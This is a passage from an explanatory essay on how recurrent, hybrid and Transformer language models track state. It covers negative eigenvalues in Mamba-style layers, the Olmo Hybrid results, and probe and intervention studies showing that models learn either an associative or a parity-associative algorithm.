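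Negative eigenvalues matter even for the light switch. A model can record whether the light is on by multiplying its state by −1 at each flip, but Mamba multiplies its state by factors between 0 and 1. *M²RNN* (2026) cites a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that models with only positive eigenvalues can't solve this problem. Circuits of fixed depth can solve it, so Mamba's weakness at tracking state goes beyond the limit it shares with Transformers.

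One such matrix can perform one swap per token. Rotating three objects takes two swaps, so *DeltaProduct* (2025) multiplies several of these matrices for each token. This allows more complex moves but requires more computation.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one of these designs at scale. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a Transformer with 7 billion parameters, with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. They also proved that hybrids can solve some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

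This is good evidence that the hybrid is better, but weaker evidence that state tracking is the reason. If state tracking were the reason, one might expect the clearest gains on code. But after pretraining, the hybrid scored 17.1 on code against 19.6 for Olmo 3, and it moved slightly ahead (32.9 against 32.1) only after a further stage of training. The hybrid also replaced layers that could attend only to a limited window of recent text, so the new layers may have helped by carrying information further. Several other large hybrids, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use Gated DeltaNet without the negative eigenvalues.

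### Two algorithms in the same architecture

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines what Transformers learn in practice, rather than what they could learn in theory. Most of the experiments fine-tuned Pythia models with 160 million parameters on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to predict the arrangement after each one.

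Some models showed the pattern of the associative algorithm, the shortcut that combines neighbouring moves in ever larger groups. Others first determined whether the total number of swaps was even or odd. In the three-object example it is odd, which leaves only BAC, ACB and CBA. These models then seemed to choose among the remaining arrangements by grouping moves in the same way. Li and colleagues call this the parity-associative algorithm. Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes used different algorithms.

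The researchers distinguished the two kinds of model with interventions and probes. In the interventions, they changed the first move of a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer, from the start of the sequence up to some position. If a model combines moves in growing groups, information about the first move reaches later positions with each layer, so the restored part must get exponentially longer to bring back the original answer. This happened in both kinds of model. In the second kind, restoring a part of intermediate length often produced an arrangement with the wrong parity, as one would expect if the model had computed parity separately in an earlier layer.

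The linear probe results matched the intervention results in every model. Probes could recover parity from early layers of the parity-associative models, but in the associative models they could recover it only from the last layer or not at all. The parity-associative models also had attention heads that attend to moves with an odd number of swaps. Li and colleagues found no sign that any model applied the moves one by one or used the fixed-depth solution for three objects. They caution that a model using a given algorithm must show that algorithm's patterns, but other algorithms could produce the same patterns.

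The algorithm a model learns affects how well it generalises to longer sequences. All the models were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, but the associative models usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others. The parity-associative models still got the parity right on some sequences where they got the arrangement wrong, so the second step of their algorithm, finding the arrangement, fails first.

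GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, with or without pretraining. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if not, and model size made little difference. For these counts, the researchers classified models by their errors after 10,000 training steps instead of repeating the interventions. They could also control which algorithm a model learned by training it on a different task first. Models first trained to predict parity learned the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. New models first trained on next-word prediction, using artificial documents with topics, always learned the associative algorithm.

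### How much belongs to the architecture

Only the proofs isolate the effect of architecture, and they apply to sequences that are long relative to a model's depth. If each layer doubles the number of moves it combines, the 12 layers of Pythia-160M could handle 4,096 moves. The models that Li and colleagues trained failed soon after 100 moves, so their failures come from what they learned rather than from a limit on what a Transformer can express. The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm they learned, and therefore how many moves beyond 100 they could handle.

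No comparable proof separates LSTMs from Transformers in handling the structure of ordinary-length sentences. The LSTM's advantage on agreement recurs across runs, but it fell from 21 points to 2 when the training objective changed. These experiments used small models and little data, so they show which solution each architecture learns most easily under those conditions. A large Transformer trained on much more text may learn a different one.
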